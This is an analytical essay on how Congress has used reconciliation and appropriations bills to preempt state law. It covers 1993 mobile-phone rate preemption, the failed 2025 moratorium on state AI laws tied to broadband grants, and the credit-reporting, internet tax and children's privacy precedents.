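The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 was mainly a package of tax increases and spending cuts. One part allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses use of the airwaves, to auction licenses it had previously given away. The same part amended the Communications Act, at 47 U.S.C. 332(c)(3), to deny state and local governments "any authority to regulate the entry of or the rates charged by" mobile-phone companies. States could no longer decide which companies operated within their borders or cap what those companies charged.

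On its face, this was a ban on state regulation. How it got past the Byrd rule is uncertain, but the auctions are a likely explanation. A company will bid more for a license to serve Ohio if Ohio cannot refuse it entry or limit its prices, so supporters could present preemption as one of the terms on which the government would collect revenue. The first large auction of licenses for new mobile services ended in March 1995 and raised about $7 billion. This explanation works less well for the existing cellular companies, because the clause also freed their rates from state control even though they had not bought their licenses at auction. The clause may also have survived because no senator cared enough to object.

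If wireless preemption stayed in the reconciliation bill because of the spectrum auctions, it is a weak precedent for AI. The federal government sells no license to develop an AI model, so there is no comparable revenue to justify an AI preemption clause.

Congress replaced the state rules with federal ones. It made mobile companies common carriers, which must charge just and reasonable rates and may not discriminate unreasonably among customers, and it let customers complain to the FCC. It also allowed the FCC to exempt mobile companies from many other duties of telephone companies. The FCC did so in a 1994 order, including by freeing them from filing their prices with the government. A year later, it listed these exemptions and the end of state controls among the regulatory barriers it had removed. Customers still had the general standard and the complaint process, and they gained more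 companies to choose from as auction winners built networks in markets that had typically had only two cellular carriers.

States kept authority over "other terms and conditions" of mobile service. The House committee's report on the bill gave billing disputes, consumer protection and zoning as examples. But a rule about billing or contracts can also affect prices, and courts spent years working out which state laws survived. Minnesota required companies to get a customer's consent before changing a contract in ways that could raise the price. In *Cellco Partnership v. Mike Hatch* (2005), a federal appeals court held that this was rate regulation, because it froze the old price until the customer agreed. Earlier that year the FCC had tried to stop states from requiring or prohibiting separate charges, or "line items", on phone bills. In 2006 the Eleventh Circuit ruled against the FCC and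 treated line items as a matter for the states. The Department of Justice addressed the dispute in its *Brief for the United States* (2007), and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

### The states' petitions

The 1993 act also let states petition the FCC to keep or regain control of rates. The FCC had to grant the petition if the state proved that market conditions failed to protect customers from unjust or unreasonable prices. States that already regulated rates had until August 1994 to apply and could keep their rules until the FCC decided.

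Eight states applied: Arizona, California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Louisiana, New York, Ohio and Wyoming. California's utility commission had found that cellular prices were too high even after it urged companies to lower them. The commission asked to keep its authority for about 18 months while it finished a study, according to RCR Wireless' *CARRIERS OPPOSE STATE OVERSIGHT OF CALIFORNIA'S CELLULAR INDUSTRY*. Most commenters at the FCC opposed the request.

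No state's petition succeeded. The FCC rejected seven on 11 May 1995 (Gregson 1995, *FCC RULES LOCAL PUBLIC UTILITIES CAN'T REGULATE WIRELESS CHARGES*). Wyoming had withdrawn the eighth after its legislature passed a deregulation bill. Connecticut sued, arguing that the FCC had applied a standard different from the statute's and that the evidence did not support its decision. A federal appeals court found no merit in either argument (Newman 1996, *Connecticut Dep't Of Pub. Util. Control v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*). The California Public Utilities Commission (1997) later concluded that it had no jurisdiction even to hear complaints that a cellular company's rates were unlawful.

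These refusals do not prove that the FCC was biased. An impartial agency might also have turned the states down, because they had to show that the market was failing just as new licenses were about to bring in competitors. Still, the petition process did little for the states. If an AI clause offered a similar process, its value to a state would depend heavily on which federal agency decided and whether the state or the industry had the burden of proof.

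### Cell equipment in the 2012 payroll-tax law

Congress limited local power over wireless networks again in February 2012, in the Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act. The act extended a payroll-tax cut for about 160 million workers that was due to expire at the end of the month. Like the 1993 act, it authorized spectrum auctions, which helped pay for its other provisions. But it was an ordinary bill rather than a reconciliation bill, so its preemption clause, section 6409, did not have to affect the budget. The bill did need support from both parties in the Senate, where it passed 60 to 36.

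Section 6409 covers requests to add, remove or replace transmission equipment on an existing wireless tower or base station. A state or local government "may not deny, and shall approve" such a request if it does not substantially change the structure's physical dimensions. A town therefore cannot refuse a qualifying replacement antenna because residents dislike how it looks, though it can still apply its ordinary zoning process to a new tower, within limits that Congress set in 1996.

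The clause was much narrower than the one from 1993 and worked differently. Towns still handled the permit applications, but they had to approve them. Congress did not define a substantial change, so the FCC did so in 2014. Under its rules, a company can generally make a tower outside a public right-of-way 10 percent taller, or add one more set of antennas up to 20 feet above the existing ones, whichever allows more height. If a town does not decide within 60 days, the company can notify it and treat the request as approved. Local governments challenged these rules in court and lost in 2015.

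## The moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill

In 2025 Republicans tried to use a reconciliation bill to block state regulation of AI, as Congress had done for mobile phones in 1993. The bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained much of President Trump's tax and spending agenda. The House passed the provision as a plain ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition for receiving federal money so that it could get past the Byrd rule. He was still changing it two days before the Senate voted to remove it.

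### The House version

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the first text of the moratorium on 11 May as section 43201 of the bill. Most of that section concerned the government's own computers. It gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old business systems and deploy AI through 2035, Government Executive (2025) reported. Subsection (c) barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to a legislative tracker at Tech Policy Press. The committee approved its part of the bill 29 to 24, along party lines.

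The wording changed before the full House voted. The new clause covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", but exempted laws with criminal penalties, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The interstate-commerce limit probably excluded little, since companies sell most AI products across state lines. The criminal exemption mattered more because it would have let a state prosecute someone for making child sexual abuse material with AI, though the state could not have enforced an audit requirement backed by civil fines. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

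The ban had little chance in the Senate in that form. LawAI, a research institute, conceded that state AI rules might affect the federal budget a little, for instance by changing what agencies pay for AI products, but considered such effects remote and incidental to the clause's purpose. Sponsors could still have defended the ban as a term or condition of federal spending, which is presumably why the bill paired it with $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its computers. LawAI found this argument hard to believe, because the department could make those updates whether or not states regulated AI.

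### Broadband grants as the condition

Cruz needed federal money that states wanted, and his committee had jurisdiction over a large source of it. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) pays for internet connections in places that lack good ones. Congress created it in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it $42.45 billion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, makes the grants to 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). The states pass the money to internet providers, which build the networks.

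By June 2025 NTIA had obligated, or legally committed, all of the original money to the states. But the states still needed federal approval of their final plans before they could spend it on construction. A condition imposed then could affect them after years of planning but before any cable was laid.

The Senate committee's text of 5 June dropped the House's ban, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz instead proposed to shut states that regulate AI out of the $42 billion fund. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that this draft still resembled a stand-alone ban and would probably fail the Byrd rule. In the next version, Cruz tied the restriction more closely to the money and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

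The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, first cleared the clause on the weekend of 21 June. By then the bill included $500 million in new BEAD money for AI infrastructure. It set aside $25 million of this for NTIA to negotiate bulk-purchase contracts, known as master services agreements, on behalf of the grant recipients. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that the set-aside had helped the clause through. The contracts were unrelated to state regulation of AI, but they gave the section some budgetary content. The Congressional Budget Office had also found that parts of the section now had a small effect on the budget.

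### How much money was at risk

When Cruz released the revised text on 25 June, he said the pause was voluntary, because a state would have to accept it only if it chose to take a share of the new $500 million. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025).

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the text put all $42.45 billion at risk. She explained why in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The revised text blocked obligations under "this section" for any state that did not comply. Because Cruz was amending the BEAD statute, "this section" meant the entire program. No state had yet obligated money to its internet providers, so every state would have had to certify that it was pausing its AI laws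 before it could do so, even if it wanted none of the new funds. The text also gave NTIA a new power to deobligate, or take back, a noncompliant state's grant. NTIA could then award the money again with the AI condition attached.

Cantwell was leading the opposition, but her reading had support outside the Senate. In the LawAI memo *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought a court would most likely find that the condition applied to all of the BEAD money.

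MacDonough then reopened her review. She met Cruz and Cantwell on the night of 25 June, and Cantwell told reporters the next day that the parliamentarian had asked for a rewrite. Cruz's office refused to discuss private consultations, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. On 27 June Senate Democrats announced her conclusion that the clause could stay in the bill if its conditions "only apply to the new $500 million", as quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). A likely reason is that the bill itself spent only the new money, so a condition on grants that Congress had funded in 2021 would not have been a term of any spending in the bill.

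The text of 29 June limited the freeze to the new funds. But it let NTIA take back "grant funds" from a state that accepted new money and then broke the pause, and that term was not limited to the new money. Cruz's office agreed that such a state could lose its existing grant. By the end, the two sides were arguing mostly about whether a state could really turn the new money down. Cantwell's office warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money. Cruz's office told Broadband Breakfast that she was "still wrong" (*Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, 2025). Lutnick had weakened Cruz's case by posting that the bill would create a single national standard for AI, which a voluntary program could not do unless every state joined.

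### What Utah would have had to decide

Cantwell's memo used the example of Utah, to which NTIA had obligated $317 million. Utah had passed laws that require businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI, and that create liability for some uses of AI that break consumer-protection law without proper disclosure.

If NTIA had divided the new money among the states in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received only about $3.5 million. Its $317 million was about 0.75 percent of the original program, and $475 million of the new money remained after the $25 million set-aside.

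| | Utah keeps enforcing its AI laws | Utah pauses its AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz's reading | Keeps $317 million and forgoes about $3.5 million | Gets about $320.5 million, but risks losing it if enforcement resumes |
| Cantwell's reading | Risks losing all $317 million | Keeps $317 million and may get about $3.5 million more |

On Cruz's reading, Utah had little reason to accept. It would have given up its AI laws for ten years in return for about one dollar per resident, and risked having a grant ninety times larger taken back. States that valued their AI laws would probably have refused, and states with few such laws would have taken the money. Companies would still have faced different rules in different states, the problem supporters wanted the clause to solve.

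On Cantwell's reading, Utah could have lost its whole broadband program by refusing. Few states could have accepted that loss, although some might have sued, arguing that the pressure was unconstitutional. The clause would then have worked almost like the House's national ban. But MacDonough had advised that a condition on the whole program broke the Byrd rule. The version she could approve would therefore have achieved little unless states misjudged the offer or the Commerce Department pressed them to take it.

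### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Cruz also had to keep enough Republicans on his side. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, among the most vocal Republican opponents, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. On Sunday 29 June, the two senators announced a compromise, which Blackburn's office published as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. The compromise cut the pause from ten years to five and listed more of the laws that states could keep enforcing.

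The pause remained very broad. It covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definition of an automated decision system included any computational process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. An insurer's formula for ranking applicants could qualify even if it did not involve AI.

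States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to help companies deploy AI or to simplify permits. They could also enforce "generally applicable" laws, and the compromise now listed examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But it added a requirement that these laws address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and in a way that reasonably served their broader purpose.

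A state could probably have used an ordinary fraud statute against a company that lied about its chatbot, since the same statute applies to a company that lies about its cars. An annual audit requirement for AI developers, like the one in the fictional state of Jefferson, would have been paused because it applies only to AI. It was harder to tell whether the moratorium would have covered the laws that Blackburn wanted to protect.

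One of them was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against AI imitations of their voices. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the compromise would probably not have protected it. Almost all of the act's burden falls on AI companies, so a court could easily call it disproportionate. A comma separated the test from the last item in the list, the common law made by judges, which suggested that the test applied to every item. The drafters might have meant it to apply only to common law, but common law is general by nature, so it made little sense to worry that it would single out AI.

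The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took a more favorable view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It read the new list as a clarification, because generally applicable laws were already exempt and the list only named a few kinds. It acknowledged that critics read the closing words differently. Arnold and Bullock had the stronger argument on the text. The earlier version exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test, so the compromise made protection less certain for Blackburn's favored laws even though it named them.

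The compromise also lacked the House version's exemption for criminal penalties, which would have protected a state law that made it a crime to produce child sexual abuse material with AI. Under the compromise, a participating state would have needed to show that such a law was generally applicable and passed the burden test. Judges would surely have been reluctant to strike down such a law, but defendants would have had a new argument against it.

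The Blackburn-Cruz amendment did not say who would have to prove whether a state law imposed an undue burden. A coalition of more than 130 organizations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, objected that states would have to prove that their laws did not. The amendment did require participating states to certify that they were complying, so a state unsure about one of its laws would have risked its broadband grant.

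Companies could probably have gone to court as well. Arnold and Bullock pointed out that the clause was worded as a prohibition on enforcement, and that courts have let private parties sue under similar language in the airline deregulation statute. If Tennessee had taken the new money and then sued an AI company under the ELVIS Act, the company could have used the pause as a defense even if NTIA did not object to the lawsuit. In their memo on the Byrd rule, Arnold and Bullock called this a second procedural defect, reasoning that a promise to the Commerce Department can be a term of a grant but a right for outsiders to block state lawsuits cannot. MacDonough apparently did not rule on that point.

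### Why the deal collapsed

Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than a day after announcing it. She then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to strike the clause.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's public explanation was that Congress had not done its job. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, as quoted in Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She listed online privacy and two bills to protect creators among the measures that Congress had failed to pass while states acted. Her office said in a statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, that she would not block the states until Congress passed preemptive federal laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. She was therefore willing to accept preemption if federal protections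 came with it, which fits the national framework she put forward that December.

But Congress had been just as slow on Sunday, when Blackburn made the deal. By the next day, child-safety and consumer groups, labor unions and Cantwell had all attacked the burden test, and lawyers had explained how it could undo the exceptions Blackburn had negotiated. She probably concluded that she had dropped her opposition in exchange for protections that might not hold. Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he blamed its failure partly on "outside interests".

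Even with Blackburn's support, Cruz might have lost. Republicans had 53 seats, so even if all 47 Democrats voted to strike the clause, they needed four Republicans to join them. With only three, the vote would have tied, and Vice President Vance could have broken the tie for Cruz. Besides Blackburn, the Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had been "among the most ardent opponents", The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Two more, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, backed the amendment to strike. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise and the other five had voted to strike, the Senate would have removed the clause by 52 votes to 48. Cruz needed the compromise to win over at least two of those five, and there is little sign that it did.

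### The vote of 99 to 1

Early on 1 July, during a 27-hour voting session, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

At most 53 of the 99 votes for the amendment came from senators known to have opposed the clause beforehand: the 47 Democrats and the six Republicans who had spoken against it or put their names to the amendment. The other 46 came from Republicans, including Cruz, many of whom may have liked the clause. The vote is therefore weak evidence of near-unanimous opposition to preemption, though it is often treated as such. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the amendment had the votes to pass, so a Republican who voted no would have gained nothing and could have been attacked in the next campaign for voting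 against state child-safety laws.

The known Republican opponents had different reasons for objecting. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on principle that Congress was taking away states' rights, and said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back with the clause. Blackburn mainly wanted federal protections first. Senator John Cornyn of Texas had milder concerns. He worried about the effect on his state's new AI law, but he also doubted Congress could write federal rules that would keep up with the technology. His vote to strike the clause is weak evidence of how he would vote on a narrower one.

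Because the compromise had never been adopted, senators were voting to remove the ten-year pause tied to the new BEAD money, not the five-year version or the House's outright ban. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) describes the amendment as striking the section on support for AI, so it also removed the $500 million.

Republican leaders had good reason to give up the clause. The Senate passed the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, and the House accepted the Senate's text on 3 July by 218 to 214. The bill would have failed if two of the House Republicans who voted yes had switched, and Greene had already threatened to do so. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July without any restriction on state AI laws.

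The vote-a-rama was decisive because it let Blackburn and her allies remove the moratorium without defeating the tax cuts that most of them wanted. If the bill had been closed to amendments, they would have had to choose between blocking the moratorium and passing the tax cuts.

### Money for AI and no federal safety rules

Neither chamber's version would have replaced the state laws with federal duties for AI developers. The House bill's other AI provisions included $450 million to apply AI and autonomy to naval shipbuilding, one of seven provisions that the Emerging Technology Observatory (2025), a project at Georgetown University, identified. The Senate's AI section would have expanded BEAD to let states spend the new money on building and deploying AI systems. Its main new obligation, apart from the pause, would have required states to certify that their grant recipients were using contracts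 NTIA negotiated or had found terms at least as cost-effective.

The budget rules explain much of this, because reconciliation made it easier to pay states to suspend their rules than to impose federal ones. If Cruz had offered a federal rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days, in exchange for a pause on stricter state rules, a single senator could have had the reporting rule struck because it changed neither spending nor revenue. He could recast the pause on state laws as a grant condition because states receive federal grants, but the largest AI developers do not depend on BEAD, so a similar condition would not have worked on them. He could have required safety reports from companies that built systems with the $500 million, but this would have covered only a small part of the industry and might have missed the most powerful models.

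Reconciliation procedure only partly explains why the moratorium came without a federal standard. The House was free to include one, but its Energy and Commerce Committee did not. Congress had included duties for mobile-phone companies in a reconciliation bill in 1993. The sponsors in 2025 had not agreed on what federal AI rules should look like, and a moratorium let them proceed without deciding.

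Supporters said that a pause would give Congress time to build a national framework, and the trade association TechNet argued that it would help lawmakers do so together with the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, replied that if the federal government did nothing and the states could do nothing, Congress was in effect choosing innovation over everything else. Beall's worry had a basis in the text, which did not require Congress or any agency to write safety rules by a certain date. The pause would have continued for its full term even if no one ever wrote them. AI companies would also have had less reason to accept federal rules during the pause, because it would already have freed them from many of the state rules they disliked.

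## Spending bills and the precedents in internet tax, credit reporting and children's privacy

The Byrd rule does not apply to the annual spending bills, so a preemption clause in one of them does not have to affect the budget, though it needs 60 votes in the Senate. Congress included preemption in spending bills in 1996, for credit reporting, and in 1998, for internet taxes and children's online privacy. Supporters of the AI moratorium have often cited the internet tax law as their model.

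### A limit on money and a change in the law

Congress funds most federal agencies through twelve appropriations bills for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. When a bill is late, Congress has to pass a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, or the agencies that depend on the bill shut down.

Most policy riders in spending bills limit the use of funds. They typically begin with words such as "None of the funds" and name something an agency may not do. For example, the fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce and Justice Departments, introduced in Congress, bars agencies from using its money to promote tobacco exports. Another section makes that money unavailable after the fiscal year unless the bill provides otherwise. The tobacco limit therefore lasts about a year, and Congress has to repeat it to keep it in force.

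A limit like this cannot override a state law, because it controls only federal money. If Congress barred federal agencies from spending money on state AI regulation, the fictional state of Jefferson could still use its own taxes to enforce its audit rule. Congress could instead deny a year's grants to states that enforce such rules, but as with Cruz's broadband condition, each state could refuse the money and keep its rules.

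One-year spending limits have been more useful to defenders of state law. Since December 2014, Congress has used a spending rider to bar the Justice Department from using its funds to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Marijuana stayed illegal under federal law, but in *United States v. McIntosh* (2016) a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use the rider to stop their prosecutions. The court added that Congress could drop the rider in any later year, and that prosecutors could then bring charges for the same conduct.

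Congress can also put permanent law in a spending bill. A section that amends an existing statute, or applies "hereafter", stays in force after the year's money runs out. The credit-reporting, internet tax and children's privacy provisions were all of this kind. Two of them had expiry dates, but Congress set those dates independently of the fiscal year.

### Rules against lawmaking in spending bills

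Both chambers have rules against using spending bills to change existing law. House Rule XXI forbids such provisions in a general appropriations bill, and amendments that would add them. House precedents allow a limit on funds if it applies only to the money in that bill and gives officials no new duties. A clause barring states from enforcing AI laws would plainly break the rule. A clause denying grants to states that enforce such laws is harder to classify, because officials would have to work out which state laws regulate AI, and an opponent could argue that this is a new duty.

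The rule is easy to get around, because the House majority can waive it when setting the terms of debate for a bill. In January 2026 the Rules Committee waived all objections under the rule to H.R. 7006, a bill funding financial regulators, the State Department and other agencies. The House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 7006) Making Further Consolidated Appropriations* (2026) describes the waiver as a precaution, since the committee knew of no violation. The House adopted the terms by 213 votes to 210 (House Rules Committee Democrats, *H.R. 7006*, 2026). The rule also does not apply to continuing resolutions, which House precedents do not treat as general appropriations bills.

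Senate Rule XVI lets any senator object to an amendment that adds general legislation to a spending bill. If the House has already put legislation on the subject in its version, the amendment's sponsor can claim that the amendment is relevant to the House language, and a simple majority can then vote to allow the amendment. Otherwise the sponsor needs unanimous consent or a two-thirds vote to suspend the rule. The rule covers amendments that senators offer, so it gives little protection when a finished agreement between the two chambers comes up for a single vote.

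In March 1995 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to overturn a ruling against an amendment on endangered species, and from then until July 1999 it did not enforce Rule XVI's ban on legislative amendments to spending bills. All three preemption provisions became law in that period. The lapse in enforcement probably made little difference to them, since each reached its final vote in a conference report, but it made the late 1990s an unusually easy time to legislate in a spending bill.

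### How courts read law in a spending act

*Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978) concerned a nearly finished dam that would have destroyed the habitat of an endangered fish, the snail darter. The Endangered Species Act forbade federal agencies to do this, but Congress had kept voting money for the dam, and its appropriations committees had said in their reports that they wanted it finished. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the appropriations had not changed the Act. Courts seldom find that one statute has repealed part of another without saying so. The majority thought they should be even more reluctant when the later statute is an appropriation, because legislators are entitled to assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully. The majority also cited House and Senate rules against legislating in appropriations bills.

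A year later Congress put an explicit exemption for the dam in another spending bill, and the Authority finished it.

*Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) concerned a clause that was just as explicit. Environmental groups had sued to stop logging in forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Congress responded in the Interior Department's spending act for fiscal 1990. The act set special rules for timber sales that year and declared that following them would satisfy the environmental statutes at issue in two lawsuits, which it named by case number. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had changed the law the judges would apply, rejecting an appeals court's view that Congress had told judges how to decide a case. It added that Congress may amend substantive law in an appropriations statute if it does so clearly.

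If Congress gave a federal AI office $50 million and a committee report said the office should replace state regulation, state AI laws would almost certainly remain in force under *Hill*. But a sentence in the spending act itself forbidding states to enforce those laws would have the same legal force as in a stand-alone statute. Opponents of preemption therefore need to read the bill's text closely and can worry less about committee reports.

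### Credit reporting, 1996 to 2003

Credit bureaus collect records of how people repay debts and sell them to lenders, employers and others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulated the bureaus and overrode state laws only where they were inconsistent with it, so a state could usually add protections. By the 1990s Congress wanted stronger federal rules, but reform bills had failed, partly over whether states could go further.

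The reform finally passed as part of the Omnibus Consolidated Appropriations Act, which President Clinton signed on 30 September 1996, the last day of the fiscal year. The reform generally gave credit bureaus 30 days to investigate a disputed entry. It also put duties on the banks and shops that supply the information, such as not reporting what they know to be wrong.

In return, lenders and bureaus got uniform rules on subjects including the deadline for investigating disputes, the contents of credit reports, credit offers to people whom lenders had screened in advance, and the sharing of customer information between companies under common ownership. On each subject, the act barred any state "requirement or prohibition" on the matters that the federal provision regulated. State laws on dispute deadlines and report contents remained valid if they were in force on the day the act was signed.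 The act also exempted three named provisions on other subjects, one each from California, Massachusetts and Vermont.

Jefferson could have kept a rule requiring bureaus to settle disputes within 15 days if it had adopted the rule before that date, but federal law would have blocked the same rule a month later.

This preemption had an unusual time limit. From January 2004 a state could pass a new law on the listed subjects if the law gave consumers more protection and stated that it was meant to supplement the federal act. Laws that the act had already displaced would not revive, so a state legislature would have had to pass new ones.

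In August 2003, before the preemption was due to expire, California passed a financial privacy law that let customers stop a bank from sharing their information with its affiliates. Lenders were meanwhile asking Congress to make the preemption permanent, and it did so in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act. President Bush signed the act on 4 December 2003, less than a month before states would have regained some of their power. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the federal act overrode the California provision insofar as it covered credit-report information.

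The 2003 bargain gave consumers benefits including a free credit report every year and new protections against identity theft. With these benefits on offer and a deadline approaching, preemption could pass without being attached to another bill. The House passed its version by 392 votes to 30, and the Senate passed its own by 95 to 2.

Courts still disagree about how much state law the 1996 wording displaces. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers Maine held that the wording did not automatically preempt the state's restrictions on reporting medical debt. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees credit reporting, also read the wording narrowly that year, but under new leadership it adopted a much broader reading in October 2025.

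### Internet taxes, 1998 to 2016

In the late 1990s, some states taxed the monthly fee people paid for internet access. Internet companies feared that thousands of state and local tax authorities would each create their own tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act imposed a three-year ban on new taxes on internet access and on "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if, for example, a state charges more on a book bought online than on the same book bought in a shop. The act did not affect ordinary sales taxes, and it let states keep access taxes they were already enforcing before October 1998.

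The House passed its version of the Internet Tax Freedom Act by voice vote in June 1998, and the Senate passed its own by 96 to 2 in October. Leaders then put the agreed text in that year's omnibus spending bill, which President Clinton signed on 21 October. This saved time at the end of the session. *L* in the earlier vote formula was close to zero, because hardly anyone would have voted against the package over a measure that both chambers had already approved.

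Congress also created a 19-member commission to propose a lasting policy. Most of its members agreed on a report in 2000, but they fell short of the two-thirds that the act required for formal recommendations. So the moratorium reached its first deadline without a settlement, and Congress began extending it:

- **2001:** Congress lets the ban lapse for about five weeks, then extends it to November 2003.
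- **2004:** After a lapse of more than a year, Congress extends it to 2007 and backdates the extension to cover the gap.
- **2007:** Congress extends it to 2014.
- **2014 and 2015:** Congress adds at least four short extensions to stopgap and omnibus spending laws.
- **February 2016:** A customs-enforcement law makes the ban permanent and ends the exception for older access taxes in mid-2020.

The repeated deadline for renewing the ban on internet access taxes was useful to people outside the internet industry. A group of senators wanted to let states collect sales tax from online sellers in other states, and they had tried to pair that power with a permanent ban on access taxes. When leaders attached the ban to the customs bill instead, those senators settled for a promise of a later vote. The customs bill passed the Senate 75 to 20. Congress never enacted the online sales tax measure, though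 the Supreme Court gave states much the same power in 2018.

The act's ban on "discriminatory taxes" has since been used against taxes that few people had in mind in 1998. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a state law that made out-of-state retailers collect tax if they paid Illinois websites for customer referrals. The court ruled that the law was discriminatory because it treated similar advertising in print or on the radio differently. Companies have also used the act to challenge Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising.

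### Children's online privacy, 1998

The 1998 spending law also contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the Senate had added to its internet tax bill two weeks earlier. COPPA requires websites aimed at children under 13, and other sites that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission writes the rules. State attorneys general can sue to enforce them, but the act gives parents no right to sue.

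COPPA has no expiry date. Its preemption clause bars states from imposing liability for activities the act covers if that liability is "inconsistent" with how the act treats them. Companies have argued that this blocks private lawsuits under state law because Congress left enforcement to public officials.

Two appeals courts have rejected that argument on the facts before them. In 2016 the Third Circuit let parents pursue a state privacy claim against Viacom, which they said had collected information from children on the Nickelodeon website after promising not to. The claim survived because it rested on the broken promise. *Jones v. Google* raised the question more directly. Children said that Google had tracked them on YouTube to target advertising at them without their parents' consent, which would also have violated COPPA. A trial judge dismissed their state claims as preempted, but the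 Ninth Circuit reversed in 2022. It reasoned that a state law forbidding the same conduct as COPPA is not inconsistent with it, even if the state law adds a remedy. The Federal Trade Commission supported that reading.

The law is less clear when a state demands more than COPPA does, such as a stricter form of parental consent. A company could comply with both, but it could also argue that Congress had struck a deliberate balance. COPPA has still left states much more room than the credit-reporting clause has. An AI clause that displaced only "inconsistent" state laws would probably let Jefferson's residents sue over conduct that federal law also prohibited. If the clause displaced any state requirement on "subject matter" that federal law regulated, they might have no claim.

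### The internet tax ban as a model for AI

Supporters of an AI moratorium who compare it with the internet tax ban have a fair point about interstate commerce, since internet companies also had customers in thousands of places that could each set their own rules. The internet's enormous growth after 1998 is weak evidence that the ban worked, because the internet was already growing very fast. The two measures differ greatly on most other points.

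| | State laws displaced | Existing state laws | Federal rules in their place | Original time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting, 1996 | Rules on listed subjects | Some kept | Yes | Until 2004, for new state laws |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | Access taxes and discriminatory taxes | Older access taxes kept | No | Three years |
| COPPA, 1998 | Inconsistent liability | Only consistent ones kept | Yes | None |
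| House AI moratorium, 2025 | Most non-criminal laws regulating AI | No exception for older laws | No | Ten years |

The 1998 ban covered only two kinds of tax, so internet companies still had to obey every state's laws on fraud, privacy and dangerous products. The House moratorium would have stopped enforcement of nearly every state and local civil law that specifically regulated AI, and for more than three times as long. The 1998 act also let governments keep the taxes on internet access they already had. A similar exception in 2025 would have let Utah keep its existing AI disclosure laws.

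Neither measure created federal rules to replace the state ones, but this matters less for a tax. A state that cannot tax internet access loses revenue that it can raise another way. If a state cannot require developers to report serious incidents and no federal agency does, those incidents might never become known. The precedent is therefore weakest on what critics of the AI moratorium disliked most, its lack of federal replacement rules.

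A clause modeled more closely on the 1998 act would bar only state laws that discriminate against AI. Jefferson could not forbid software from preparing tax returns while letting people prepare them, but it could set one standard of accuracy for both. This would deal with some of the laws that companies complain about, but not the hardest cases, such as an audit rule for very large models, because a judge would have no offline equivalent to compare the rule with.

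The 1996 credit-reporting law is a better model for a bargain over AI, since it combined preemption with federal duties and left some older state laws in place. But by then Congress had 26 years of experience with its own credit-reporting statute, and today it has no comparable federal law on AI developers.

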